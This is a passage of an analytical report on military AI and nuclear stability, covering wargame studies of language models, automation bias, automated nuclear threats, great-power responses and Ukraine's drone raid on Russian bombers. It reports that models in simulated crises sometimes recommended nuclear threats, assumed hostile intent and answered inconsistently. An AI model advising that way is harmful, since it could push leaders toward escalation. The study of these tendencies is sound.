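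AI recommendations can mislead leaders by leaving out options. The benchmark's arms control questions offered only cooperation or refusal. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperation with conditions. A leader who saw only the original two options would not have learned that the models would recommend a compromise.

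Unstable recommendations also let users keep asking until they get the answer they want. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an adviser who wants that answer has a 67% chance of getting it at least once in five attempts. The adviser could then show the president only that answer. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that models also give inconsistent answers when they write their own plans instead of choosing from a list.

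### Trusting software too much or too little

Bad advice does harm only if people follow it. Some people show automation bias and accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Others show algorithm aversion and reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested for aversion to AI and automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a national security identification task and compared how people used help from a human and from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were ordinary adults who faced no consequences for a mistake, so trained officers might behave differently, especially under time pressure.

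Horowitz (2026) applies similar reasoning to armed forces, arguing that they trust a new AI system too much, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves, which he calls calibration. In a hypothetical example that illustrates the stakes, an officer reviews all 1,000 of a system's recommendations, 50 of which are wrong.

| Stage | Wrong advice accepted | Good advice rejected | Total mistakes |
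|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Under-trust | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Calibration | 15 | 19 | 34 |

The officer who trusts the AI too little makes the most mistakes, but those mistakes may not be the worst. If the advice concerns nuclear warnings, accepting one false alarm could be far worse than doubting many real signals. When a ship is defending itself against incoming missiles, however, an officer who doubts a real warning could let a missile sink the ship.

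The three stages are a conceptual model that no one has measured in armed forces. The survey's least experienced participants distrusted AI, which suggests a different order. This does not directly contradict the model, because the survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they gained experience.

Horowitz expects AI's effect on stability to change as armed forces learn more about it, but learning requires feedback. An analyst who uses software to find trucks can soon discover whether it was right. Officers who use software to judge whether a rival is preparing a nuclear attack will see almost no real cases, so they could stay in the first stage for decades without knowing it. A software update can also make their experience outdated.

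In the Taiwan game, Lamparth and colleagues told some teams of experts that a new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. This had no statistically significant effect on the rules the teams recommended for using the weapon. The result is weak evidence that people find it hard to match their reliance on AI to its accuracy, because a study with only 48 teams could have missed a modest effect.

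### Automated nuclear threats

A government could also use automation to frighten an opponent. Threatening nuclear war is like a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then knows that he must swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer is similar, because the opponent may doubt that a person would start a nuclear war over a small country, but a computer will follow its program.

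Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this idea in three British surveys. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked the invaders with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack. Members of the public read one version each, and Members of Parliament (MPs) read both.

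The table shows how the automated threat changed the answers.

| Participants | Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacks | Support for attacking despite the threat | Expected chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | Higher | No significant change | Higher |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No significant change | 9 points lower | No significant change |

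The first survey included a blunt statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second omitted it, which may explain its weaker result. The MPs' answers are the most puzzling, because automation made them less willing to attack but no more convinced that Russia would launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down to a machine.

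*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), their later article for general readers, says in its subtitle that AI "could make nuclear threats more effective". Two of the three surveys support this, but participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have trouble proving that, and its opponent might think the computer was a bluff as well.

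As with deliberate entanglement, a threat that deters some attacks can still make nuclear war more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that NATO attacks despite an ordinary threat, and a 10% chance that the Russian leader then carries out the threat. Automating the threat lowers the chance of an attack to 41%, but if NATO does attack, the computer has a 90% chance of launching. The overall chance of nuclear use rises from 5% to about 37%.

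This calculation leaves out accidents. The surveys measured what people believe about accidents, not how often an automated system would have one. An attack in another domain could also accidentally trigger the system. CSIS warns that a state trying to counter a rival's algorithms could blind the rival and trigger an automated "dead hand" like the Soviet Perimeter system. For example, a cyberattack meant to disable conventional targeting software might also cut the link the launch computer uses to confirm that the country's leaders are still alive.

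### Escalation from one domain to another

Rivera and colleagues opened some of their simulations with a cyberattack, which is the closest the games come to testing cross-domain escalation. The cyberattack made no consistent difference. GPT-3.5's average score was 17.8 after the cyberattack and 20.9 with no initial conflict, while GPT-4's averages were 11.8 and 9.8, and the margins of error overlap. None of the five models used nuclear weapons more often after the cyberattack.

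This is some evidence against the idea that merely mentioning a cyberattack pushes language models towards nuclear war. The game was a poor test of entanglement, because its actions could target only a country as a whole, so a model could not disable a satellite and then discover that the satellite also warned of nuclear attack. None of the 30 actions in Payne's games involved satellites or computer networks either.

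Payne's simulated accidents are more relevant because the opponent had to guess the reason for each escalation, as the owner of a disabled satellite would, and the models assumed hostile intent. An AI adviser with the same tendency could make an ambiguous failure look like an attack. An officer with automation bias might accept that judgement, but one who distrusted the software might look for another explanation.

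The experiments described here tested either what models choose or how people react to automation, but not whether a model's advice changes what people do in a nuclear crisis. Researchers could test this directly by giving several hundred officers the same scenario about a failed satellite, providing an AI assessment to half of them, and comparing how many in each group recommended putting nuclear forces on alert.

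## How the United States, China and Russia respond to each other's military AI

The last two premises of the argument are that a state perceives the danger in a rival's military AI (premise 3) and that its response makes crises or arms races more dangerous (premise 4). Both can be tested against the arsenals, doctrines and budgets of the three largest nuclear powers, which show how governments have reacted to real threats rather than how people and models react to the invented ones in war games.

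### What would count as a response

A government that builds missiles after its rival deploys AI may have wanted the missiles anyway. Three kinds of evidence would support a causal link:

- Timing: the change follows the deployment, or at least the news that it is coming.
- Stated reasons: officials or planners cite the rival's AI.
- Fit: the change suits that threat better than it suits other explanations.

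A government's stated reasons for a military change are the easiest evidence of its cause to find, but the least reliable. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, observes that China and the United States each describe the other's nuclear strategy as dangerous and their own as a response to it, so each would blame the other whatever the real cause. How closely the change matches a threat from AI deserves more weight. If a country suddenly bought decoys designed to fool image-recognition software, AI would be the obvious explanation, whereas extra warheads could be a response to many different concerns.

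### What Chinese experts fear

Chinese specialists have written about AI and nuclear weapons for years, and they disagree. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* surveys the debate.

Cyberattacks cause the most concern. Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology argued in 2021 that AI-enabled attacks could "paralyse" nuclear systems so quickly that a government would have little time to work out who was responsible, and would therefore face pressure to use its nuclear weapons. Other writers cite American efforts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme by hacking as a sign of what China might face. Some expect AI to help defenders as well.

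Opinions on drones are more divided. An article in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, warned in 2021 that swarms could get through air defences and destroy launchers, command posts and warning systems. The attacker would then have "unilaterally assured destruction" rather than the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A year earlier, sceptics had argued that drones with conventional explosives can do little damage to a hardened silo, have less range than ballistic missiles, and would struggle to reach launchers hidden in mountain caves.

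Chinese analysts see better submarine detection as both a threat and an opportunity. China has six operational missile submarines to the United States' 14, and one expert in Beijing notes that the Chinese boats perform worse than those of other nuclear powers. Better detection would therefore hurt China badly. But cheap underwater drones might also let China watch the narrow passages that American submarines use. Sceptics doubt that anyone could deploy enough drones to detect either country's submarines.

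A 2025 publication of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies comes closest to matching premises 3 and 4. It treats American plans to use AI in parts of nuclear command as a threat to China's ability to retaliate, and predicts that China will respond with missiles that are more mobile and better at penetrating defences.

These writings are good evidence that Chinese experts perceive a danger, but much weaker evidence that China's leaders do. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Zhao thinks that many senior officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy. The experts' fears also come partly from foreign sources. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) cites two military analysts who based their account of AI's nuclear uses on a British scholar's article. Zhao adds that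 American academic debates about whether the United States could disarm a rival have reinforced Beijing's concerns. Chinese and Western authors who describe the same danger may therefore be repeating one argument instead of confirming it independently.

### China's nuclear build-up

The Pentagon estimated that China had about 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2024, and expects more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2021, outside researchers discovered three fields with hundreds of new missile silos. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) reviews the explanations for this growth.

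Several scholars think China fears for its ability to retaliate, mainly because of American missile defences and tactical nuclear weapons. Others think Xi Jinping wants great-power status or wants to deter the United States from defending Taiwan. Zhao stresses domestic politics, saying that the small, secretive circle around Xi, chosen for loyalty, has left little room to argue against expansion.

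The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, four years before China's new missile silos came to light, so China could have been reacting to American AI. But the silos also followed Xi Jinping's rise to power in 2012 and decades of Chinese worry about missile defence, so the timing alone does not show why China built them.

The size of China's arsenal is no more helpful. If China wants 20 warheads to reach their targets after an American first strike, the number it needs depends on what share would survive the strike and what share of the survivors would get past missile defences.

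| Share that survives a first strike | Share of survivors that gets past defences | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 40 |
| 50% | 50% | 80 |
| 20% | 50% | 200 |
| 20% | 20% | 500 |
| 10% | 20% | 1,000 |

Software that finds launchers lowers the share of warheads expected to survive a first strike, missile defence lowers the share of survivors expected to reach their targets, and the two effects multiply. A nervous planner could justify 1,000 warheads on these grounds without seeking prestige or coercive power, though a planner who did want those things could use the same calculation as an excuse.

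The types of weapon are more revealing. Silos do not move, so an enemy needs no AI to find them. A country worried mainly that enemies were getting better at finding its missiles might be expected to buy decoys and tunnels instead, but one that had given up on hiding might choose silos. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of 300 silos would use up 600, and the owner could try to fire before they landed. Silos therefore fit a general fear of a disarming strike, with AI as one possible reason. Tactical nuclear weapons, which Cheng thinks China is probably considering, fit that fear badly because they add little to a country's ability to survive a first strike, though they could be useful in a war over Taiwan.

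Zhao's most recent explanation of the build-up, as Semafor summarises it, is that Chinese leaders believed China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness and wanted to undermine "US confidence in its overall dominance". If this political explanation is right, American restraint in AI would do little to slow the build-up. The technical fears are probably real too. In *Managing the Impact of Missile Defense on U.S.-China Strategic Stability*, Zhao notes that many American military experts and some officials accept that American missile defence has encouraged China's modernisation. They have no obvious motive to concede this if they think it false.

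### China's move towards launch on warning

China used to rely on absorbing an attack and retaliating later. Being able to launch promptly would be a major departure from that policy, according to Princeton's Science and Global Security programme. The Pentagon now thinks China has put missiles in more than 100 of its new silos, and that these are "very likely intended" to support launch on warning, as reported in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025).

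China can launch a nuclear missile from a silo on warning only if the missile already has a warhead. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, a survey for the Federation of American Scientists, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) think China normally keeps most of its warheads in storage. They estimate that about 34 might have been on missiles in January 2026, some of them probably on submarines, but stress that this number is very uncertain. If that estimate and the estimate of how many silos held missiles are both right, at least two-thirds of those silos held missiles without warheads, and China was preparing for a launch-on-warning posture more than operating one.

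China's 2015 defence white paper already gave priority to early warning and rapid response, two years before Project Maven, so American AI did not start this change. Russian help also mattered. In 2019, Vladimir Putin singled out China's early-warning system as an area for cooperation (Baev, 2026).

China's response includes AI. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) contrasts Chinese research with an American rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two physically different kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radars, to each confirm an attack before the United States retaliates. China has both kinds, but its researchers want to use machine learning to merge the data into a single assessment, which can hide which sensor detected what.

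Richter and Tom conclude that China probably has no such rule. They cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about missing real events, while American military analysts worried more about false alarms. In 2025 a Chinese military university publicised praise for a missile-force official who had removed security measures that slowed command.

Some evidence points the other way. A 2021 article in PLA Daily used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation, and Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that higher readiness among the major powers would produce more false alarms. China's actual launch procedures are secret, and its military may have strict rules that its engineers never discuss in journals. The warning posture is still the best Chinese evidence for premise 4 because, whatever caused it,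 it gives leaders less time and makes them more dependent on software.

### Is multi-domain precision warfare an answer to the American network?

American officials say China developed multi-domain precision warfare, its concept for attacking an opponent's weak points, to counter the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces. The trade outlet C4ISRNET reported this claim in 2022.

The dates are consistent with this claim, since the American plan was about two years old when the Chinese concept appeared in 2021. But its central idea, paralysing an opponent's networks, dates from the 1990s. The claim also rests on American officials' reading of Chinese texts. One of them, speaking anonymously, described what the concept is for, but that is not a Chinese planner's account of why the PLA adopted it.

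China would want to connect its own sensors and weapons even without the American plan. Its concept is therefore best seen as a response to thirty years of American networked warfare, and most recently to the new American programme. Both countries' networks include AI, but their rivalry in networked warfare began without it.

### Russia's 2024 doctrine

Russia published a new nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. The 2020 version allowed nuclear use if Russia had reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way. The new version also allows it in response to a massed launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross the Russian border. It further allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity, whereas the old text required a threat to the state's existence.

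The concern about mass drone attacks in Russia's nuclear doctrine may not be a reaction to military AI, even though software makes it easier to send many drones at once. The doctrine does not mention AI, and Russian planners feared a massed American attack by aircraft and cruise missiles long before drones had much autonomy. The 2020 version already listed attack drones among the dangers that nuclear deterrence should counter.

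The war in Ukraine explains the changes to Russia's nuclear doctrine better than drone technology does. Putin announced them in September 2024, while Ukraine was asking for permission to fire Western missiles deep into Russia, and Russia published the text two days after news that Washington had agreed. Another new clause, which relates to Ukraine's allies rather than to drones, treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. Kristensen and Korda, writing for SIPRI, find that several nuclear-armed states, not only Russia, appear to be giving nuclear weapons a larger role and lowering the threshold for their use.

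Since Russia published its nuclear doctrine, Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones over the border in a single night, and in June 2025 it used drones hidden in lorries to attack nuclear-capable bombers at several Russian air bases. The doctrine permits a nuclear response to such attacks but does not require one, and Russia answered with conventional weapons. The doctrine may therefore have been meant mainly to frighten opponents. It could still matter in a war with NATO, where Russia might see a large drone raid as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

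### Poseidon

Russia's most striking example of autonomy in a nuclear weapon is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. Putin presented it in 2018 with several other new weapons. According to *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026), he described the new delivery systems as a direct response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defences until 2002.

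A torpedo passes underneath any missile defence, so an American decision about land-based interceptors helped to produce a Russian weapon at sea. This fits the argument about cross-domain effects well. However, missile defence prompted the weapon, and autonomy was needed only because a vehicle crossing an ocean underwater cannot count on receiving instructions from home.

How far Poseidon has progressed is disputed. Horowitz mentions doubts about whether it exists, while Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it under nuclear power. Deploying Poseidon would add little to Russia's ability to destroy American cities, since its missiles can already do that, but it would give Russia a weapon with nobody on board to stop it if something went wrong.

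### How Washington uses Chinese and Russian programmes

In the 2019 public summary of its first AI strategy, the Pentagon warned that Chinese and Russian investment in military AI threatened to erode American advantages. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research body, calls the direction China takes the most important variable in the nuclear balance. It cites Chinese work on AI to manage warships, language models to evaluate threats, and uncrewed vehicles for surveillance and attack.

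Some American military AI programmes respond to conventional threats rather than to rivals' AI. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles, and justified it as a response to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people.

The Pentagon's fears about Chinese sensing also concern conventional forces more than nuclear ones. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) on China lists more than 500 Chinese satellites capable of reconnaissance and describes automated detection and tracking from low orbit. The Pentagon expects the satellites to help China find aircraft carriers, and thinks Chinese strikes would probably be effective up to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland. The United States could lose a war over Taiwan if its carriers were threatened, which gives Washington a reason to buy drones and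 protect its satellites. But a threat to carriers would not stop American submarines from retaliating, so Washington has little reason to fear a disarming strike.

American worries about China's nuclear weapons centre on warheads. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US nuclear forces, as saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". The Pentagon reported slower warhead production in 2024, but officials who have underestimated a rival several times tend to assume the worst next time.

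The American response then gives China a new worry. In August 2026 the senior Pentagon official Elbridge Colby called for "rationally employable, limited options" for using nuclear weapons, according to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Colby presented them as a way to manage escalation in a conventional war. According to Zhao, Chinese analysts consider a nuclear strategy aggressive if it uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats or aims to win a nuclear war. They could easily interpret Colby's remarks as describing a strategy that does both.

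### Golden Dome and AI

In January 2025, President Trump ordered Golden Dome, an American plan for a layered defence against missiles, aircraft and drones. Lamb and Grego explain that it is supposed to use weapons on land, at sea and in space to stop attacks by any adversary, including Russia and China. The order also calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch.

The order lists sensors and interceptors but not AI. Missile defence would still depend heavily on software, especially boost-phase defence, which hits a missile while its engines are burning. Suppose the engines burn for three minutes, satellites need 45 seconds to detect the launch and work out where the missile is heading, and an interceptor needs two minutes to reach it. That leaves 15 seconds to decide whether to fire. Nobody could consult a president in that time, so officers would have to approve the rules in advance and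 let software apply them. Lamb and Grego warn that a boost-phase defence would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes. For example, the software might shoot down a rocket carrying a satellite.

AI cannot remove the main obstacle to space-based missile defense, which is the number of interceptors needed. An American Physical Society study found that stopping ten solid-fuel missiles would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit. Interceptors circle the earth, so at any given moment most are too far away to reach the missiles, and better software does not change their orbits.

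A Chinese news site cited this study alongside a former American official's claim that 273 interceptors could achieve a 96% success rate. *China's Responses to the U.S. "Golden Dome" Missile Defense Initiative* (Van Oudenaren, 2025) reports that the site concluded Golden Dome would harm stability whether it was a real threat or a "paper tiger". Lamb and Grego agree, but for a different reason. They argue that rivals plan for what a defence might become, so even an ineffective one can lead them to build more weapons.

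### How Beijing and Moscow have reacted

In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, China and Russia said the American Golden Dome system would "seriously imperil strategic stability". They were particularly concerned about American attempts to suppress missile launches. Later that month, China's foreign ministry complained about weapons in space, and its defence ministry compared the project to opening Pandora's box. In August 2026, Russia was still warning that Golden Dome could set off a catastrophic arms race in space, according to *Cúpula Dourada dos EUA ameaça a estabilidade global e a segurança* (2026), published by the state outlet Sputnik Brasil. None of the official Chinese objections that Van Oudenaren collected concerns AI.

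China has acted on its objections to missile defence before, even though doing so harmed its own interests. In 2017 it punished South Korea economically for accepting a single American anti-missile battery meant to counter North Korea. This suggests that its concern about Golden Dome is sincere, although the Chinese statements do not mention that China's own growing missile force may have encouraged the project. One Chinese newspaper did concede that Russia's hypersonic missiles might be among the reasons for it.

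It is too early to attribute any new weapons to Golden Dome. China's silos and Russia's Poseidon came before it. Lamb and Grego expect both countries to add warheads and anti-satellite weapons, and Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) argues that the system could cause an arms race without providing the protection it promises. Russia could respond faster than China, by putting more warheads on its existing missiles now that New START has expired. The clearest sign of a Chinese response would be faster warhead production after 2025, because production had slowed the year before.

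China is also working on missile warning. Oneindia's *China Test Real-Time Global Missile Tracker, Leaps Ahead of US Golden Dome* describes a prototype data platform that the PLA has tested. The headline compares a system for tracking missiles with one meant to shoot them down, which is much harder.

### Responses to AI itself

The best evidence that one power's AI has influenced another comes from the 2026 war with Iran. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* describes a June PLA Daily commentary that called the American and Israeli campaign the first to use AI in every stage of operations, from intelligence to damage assessment. The commentary urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, citing the campaign as the reason. In August, the newspaper predicted that AI-enabled drone swarms would bring total battlefield transparency and extremely fast kill chains, according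 to the Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026* (2026).

China's interest in military AI predates the war. Su and Yuan trace it at least to a 2017 national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The war gave Chinese advocates of military AI a stronger argument, much as China's progress gives one to American advocates.

The table separates responses to AI from responses to weapons that may contain some AI.

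| Response | What it mainly answers | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| China's silos and extra warheads | American missiles, sensors and defences, plus political aims | May add to the fear of a first strike |
| China's move towards launch on warning | Fear of a first strike | A tool for faster warning |
| Multi-domain precision warfare | American networked forces | Used in both sides' networks |
| Russia's 2024 doctrine | Western help for Ukraine and long-range conventional attack | Not mentioned |
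| Poseidon | American missile defence | Some autonomy in the weapon |
| Golden Dome | Missiles, aircraft and drones | Probably coordinates sensors and interceptors |
| PLA Daily's call for faster adoption | American and Israeli use of AI against Iran | The stated reason |
| The Pentagon's first AI strategy | Chinese and Russian investment in AI | The stated reason |

When the three powers cite a rival's military AI as their reason for acting, they respond by copying it, mostly for conventional war. Their nuclear responses have older causes. Premise 3 therefore looks stronger than premise 4, because all three pay attention to each other's technology, but nobody has yet shown that AI by itself led one of them to build a nuclear weapon or put one on alert. It is harder to rule out that AI adds to a threat that also has other causes. A Chinese planner who fears American missiles will fear them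 more if software might guide them to mobile launchers, and no public document would reveal how much more.

### Does confidence in retaliation make states more careful?

The three powers can also be used to test Horowitz's theory that states unsure of their ability to retaliate will take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces. AI may add speed and endurance but reduce reliability, and a state that is sure it can retaliate gains little by accepting that risk. The test can only be rough because, according to SIPRI, it is increasingly unclear how much AI is used in nuclear command.

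The United States fits the theory well. It has good reason to trust its missile submarines, and its officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. When the Air Force was developing the B-21 bomber in 2016, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers and missiles said he liked having "the man in the loop", especially for nuclear missions. In its 2022 nuclear review, the government promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. The Pentagon has quickly adopted AI for conventional targeting, so this caution is specific to nuclear weapons.

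Russia fits the theory less well. It has about 4,300 warheads, with missiles on submarines and trucks, and should be nearly as confident as the United States in its ability to retaliate. Yet it has gone furthest towards uncrewed nuclear weapons, and Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's perceived weakness in conventional forces, which might make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That explanation is reasonable but differs from the theory, because a state can be weak in conventional war and still be certain of its ability to retaliate. Fear of future missile defences would fit the theory better, since a weapon that survives a first strike is useless if it cannot get through them.

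China is the hardest test of the theory. Its smaller arsenal and noisier submarines have given it the most reason to doubt its ability to retaliate, so the theory predicts that it will take the most risks. Its interest in merging warning data and reacting quickly fits this prediction. But China seems to keep most of its warheads in storage, its experts have argued against automated retaliation, and Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The theory also predicts that China will become more careful as its arsenal grows. So far, its reliance on fast warning has grown along with its arsenal, although it may become more careful once its new forces are complete.

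A comparison of three countries cannot settle whether confidence explains restraint, partly because the countries differ in other ways. Horowitz suggests that authoritarian governments, which often distrust their own officers, may judge the risks and benefits of automation differently from democracies. The United States is both the most confident of the three and the only democracy, so either could explain its restraint.

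If the theory is right, a country that undermines its rival's confidence also makes the rival's software more dangerous. If American missile defenses led Beijing to doubt its ability to retaliate, it might trust a warning that software had generated from combined sensor data, when it would otherwise have checked that warning against a separate radar.

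## How regional rivals, allies and non-nuclear states are drawn in

A country without nuclear weapons, or even a large air force, can damage a great power's nuclear forces. In Operation Spider's Web, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used small drones to attack Russian air bases as far away as Siberia and destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear missiles.

### Operation Spider's Web

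The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) prepared Operation Spider's Web for 18 months. According to its *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, it delivered 150 drones into Russia. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* describes how agents hid the drones in wooden cabins on cargo lorries. Russian drivers who did not know what they were carrying parked near air bases at agreed times. The cabin roofs opened by remote control, 117 drones took off, and the lorries then blew up. Air defences had almost no time to react because the drones took off just outside the bases. Each drone cost $600 to $1,000.

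The drones attacked Olenya in the Arctic, Belaya in Siberia (more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine), and the Dyagilevo and Ivanovo bases nearer the border. Russia's defence ministry also reported an attack in the Amur region, near China, but nobody has confirmed any damage there.

The number of aircraft lost is disputed. The head of the SBU claimed 41 were destroyed, while NATO estimated 10 to 13 destroyed and another 40 damaged (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). American officials thought the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed 10 or 11, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* counted 15 wrecks on satellite images and up to 23 aircraft in drone footage. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, put the probable loss at seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers, four shorter-range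 Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo aircraft, all at Belaya and Olenya.

Satellite images show burnt-out wrecks clearly but can miss a hole in a wing, so the figures for destroyed aircraft are more reliable than those for damaged ones. Almost a year later, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) still listed seven Tu-95s and four Tu-22M3s as destroyed.

The loss barely affected Russia's ability to retaliate. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 200 of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, or about 11%, are at bomber bases. The seven bombers lost were about 11% of the roughly 65 that Russia had for the strategic nuclear mission, so the attack removed the means of delivering roughly 1% of the deployed strategic warheads.

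Replacing the bombers is harder. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, says Russia builds one strategic bomber a year. The aircraft stood close together in the open, partly because only four Russian airfields could house them permanently. Another reason, according to Starchak, is that Russian planners still assumed fear of a nuclear response would deter anyone from attacking part of the nuclear force.

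### What the AI did

Human pilots flew most of the mission, steering the drones through Russia's mobile phone network and watching through onboard cameras. Mobile connections can lag or fail, so each drone used ArduPilot, free autopilot software that keeps an aircraft level and on course between commands. ArduPilot relies mostly on fixed rules rather than machine learning. The SBU's head said each operator had a specific aircraft to hit and a model of the terrain around it, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

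Accounts differ on how the drones used machine learning. The SBU said in a statement quoted by Janes that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) describes simple algorithms, reportedly trained on pictures of Russian aircraft models in Ukrainian museums. Such algorithms could help a drone aim at a fuel tank or a missile mount. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* makes the strongest claim, that drones found and struck targets independently. But the other CSIS account notes that nobody has publicly confirmed autonomous strikes, and the think tank CEPA found no direct evidence that machine vision guided the final dive.

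The cautious accounts fit the SBU's description of its pilots better. AI was probably a backup for lost connections and perhaps an aiming aid. Without it, fewer drones might have hit their targets, but the lorries and the secrecy would have worked just as well. The operation is therefore strong evidence of a cross-domain link, since lorries on land and a civilian phone network exposed part of a nuclear force to attack from the air, but it is weaker evidence about AI. AI could matter more if Russia responds by switching off mobile networks near its bases, because a drone that recognises a bomber by itself would not need the network.

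### Russia's response

Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump by phone that he would have to respond to Ukraine's drone attack. On the night of 5 June, Russia launched 407 drones and decoys and 45 missiles at Ukraine, according to the Ukrainian air force's count reported in Ukrainska Pravda's *Air Force on repelling Russian attack on 6 June* (2025). Strategic bombers fired 36 of the missiles, so the surviving fleet was flying combat missions again within five days of the drone attack. The Russian strikes killed at least three people and injured 49, according to BBC's *Russia launches 'massive' strikes days after Ukrainian drone attack*. Russia's defence ministry described them as a response to "terrorist acts".

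It is hard to tell how much of this was retaliation, because Russia had sent 472 drones the night before Spider's Web. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that American officials thought the main response was still to come.

Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although its 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use after attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces. CSIS found no public sign of a change in Russia's nuclear posture. Wan notes that some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response and some military bloggers demanded one, but officials did not join them.

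The lasting change was that Russia moved most of its Tu-95s to Ukrainka, in the Far East, as Kristensen and colleagues found. *More Russian Tu-95s sit idle than Ukraine destroyed* (Zoria, 2026) reports a count in which 24 of 55 Tu-95s were active, 22 of them about 6,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The distance gives some protection from Ukrainian drones, but if most of the active bombers share one base, an American missile could destroy more of them at once. Russia's response to a conventional threat may therefore have left it slightly more exposed to a nuclear attack.

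### What the missing escalation proves

Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats Ukraine's Spider's Web operation as part of a wider failure of nuclear deterrence. Ukraine defied Russia's nuclear threats, and Iran attacked Israel, including its reactor at Dimona in March 2026, even though most observers believe Israel has nuclear weapons. The article recommends relying less on threats of retaliation and more on making attacks fail. It also acknowledges that fear of nuclear war still keeps Russia and NATO from fighting each other directly.

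Starchak offers a narrower explanation, that Russia's strategic bombers had become ordinary weapons of war and legitimate targets because Russia had used them for years to fire conventional missiles. On this view, Russia's nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States, and an attack within a local war does not trigger it.

Starchak's reading is easier to defend, but the record is too short to show that such attacks are safe. Ukraine has attacked Russian nuclear-capable bombers, their missiles or warning radars at least six times since 2022. The most recent attack was in July 2026, when Ukraine said it had destroyed another Tu-95 (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Ukraine Says SBU Destroyed Tu-95 Bomber 800 km Inside Russia*). If each attack had carried a 5% chance of a nuclear response, the chance of no such response in six attacks would have been 74%. At 10% per attack, it would have been 53%.

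Several conditions also made Spider's Web less frightening than it might have been. Ukraine admitted responsibility, used its own drones and had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. Russia kept its submarines and land-based missiles. The same attack would be more frightening if the United States carried it out, or if the target kept most of its warheads on aircraft. In Reuters' *Trump envoy says risk levels 'going way up'* (2025), Trump's envoy Keith Kellogg said the danger came from not knowing what the other side would do.

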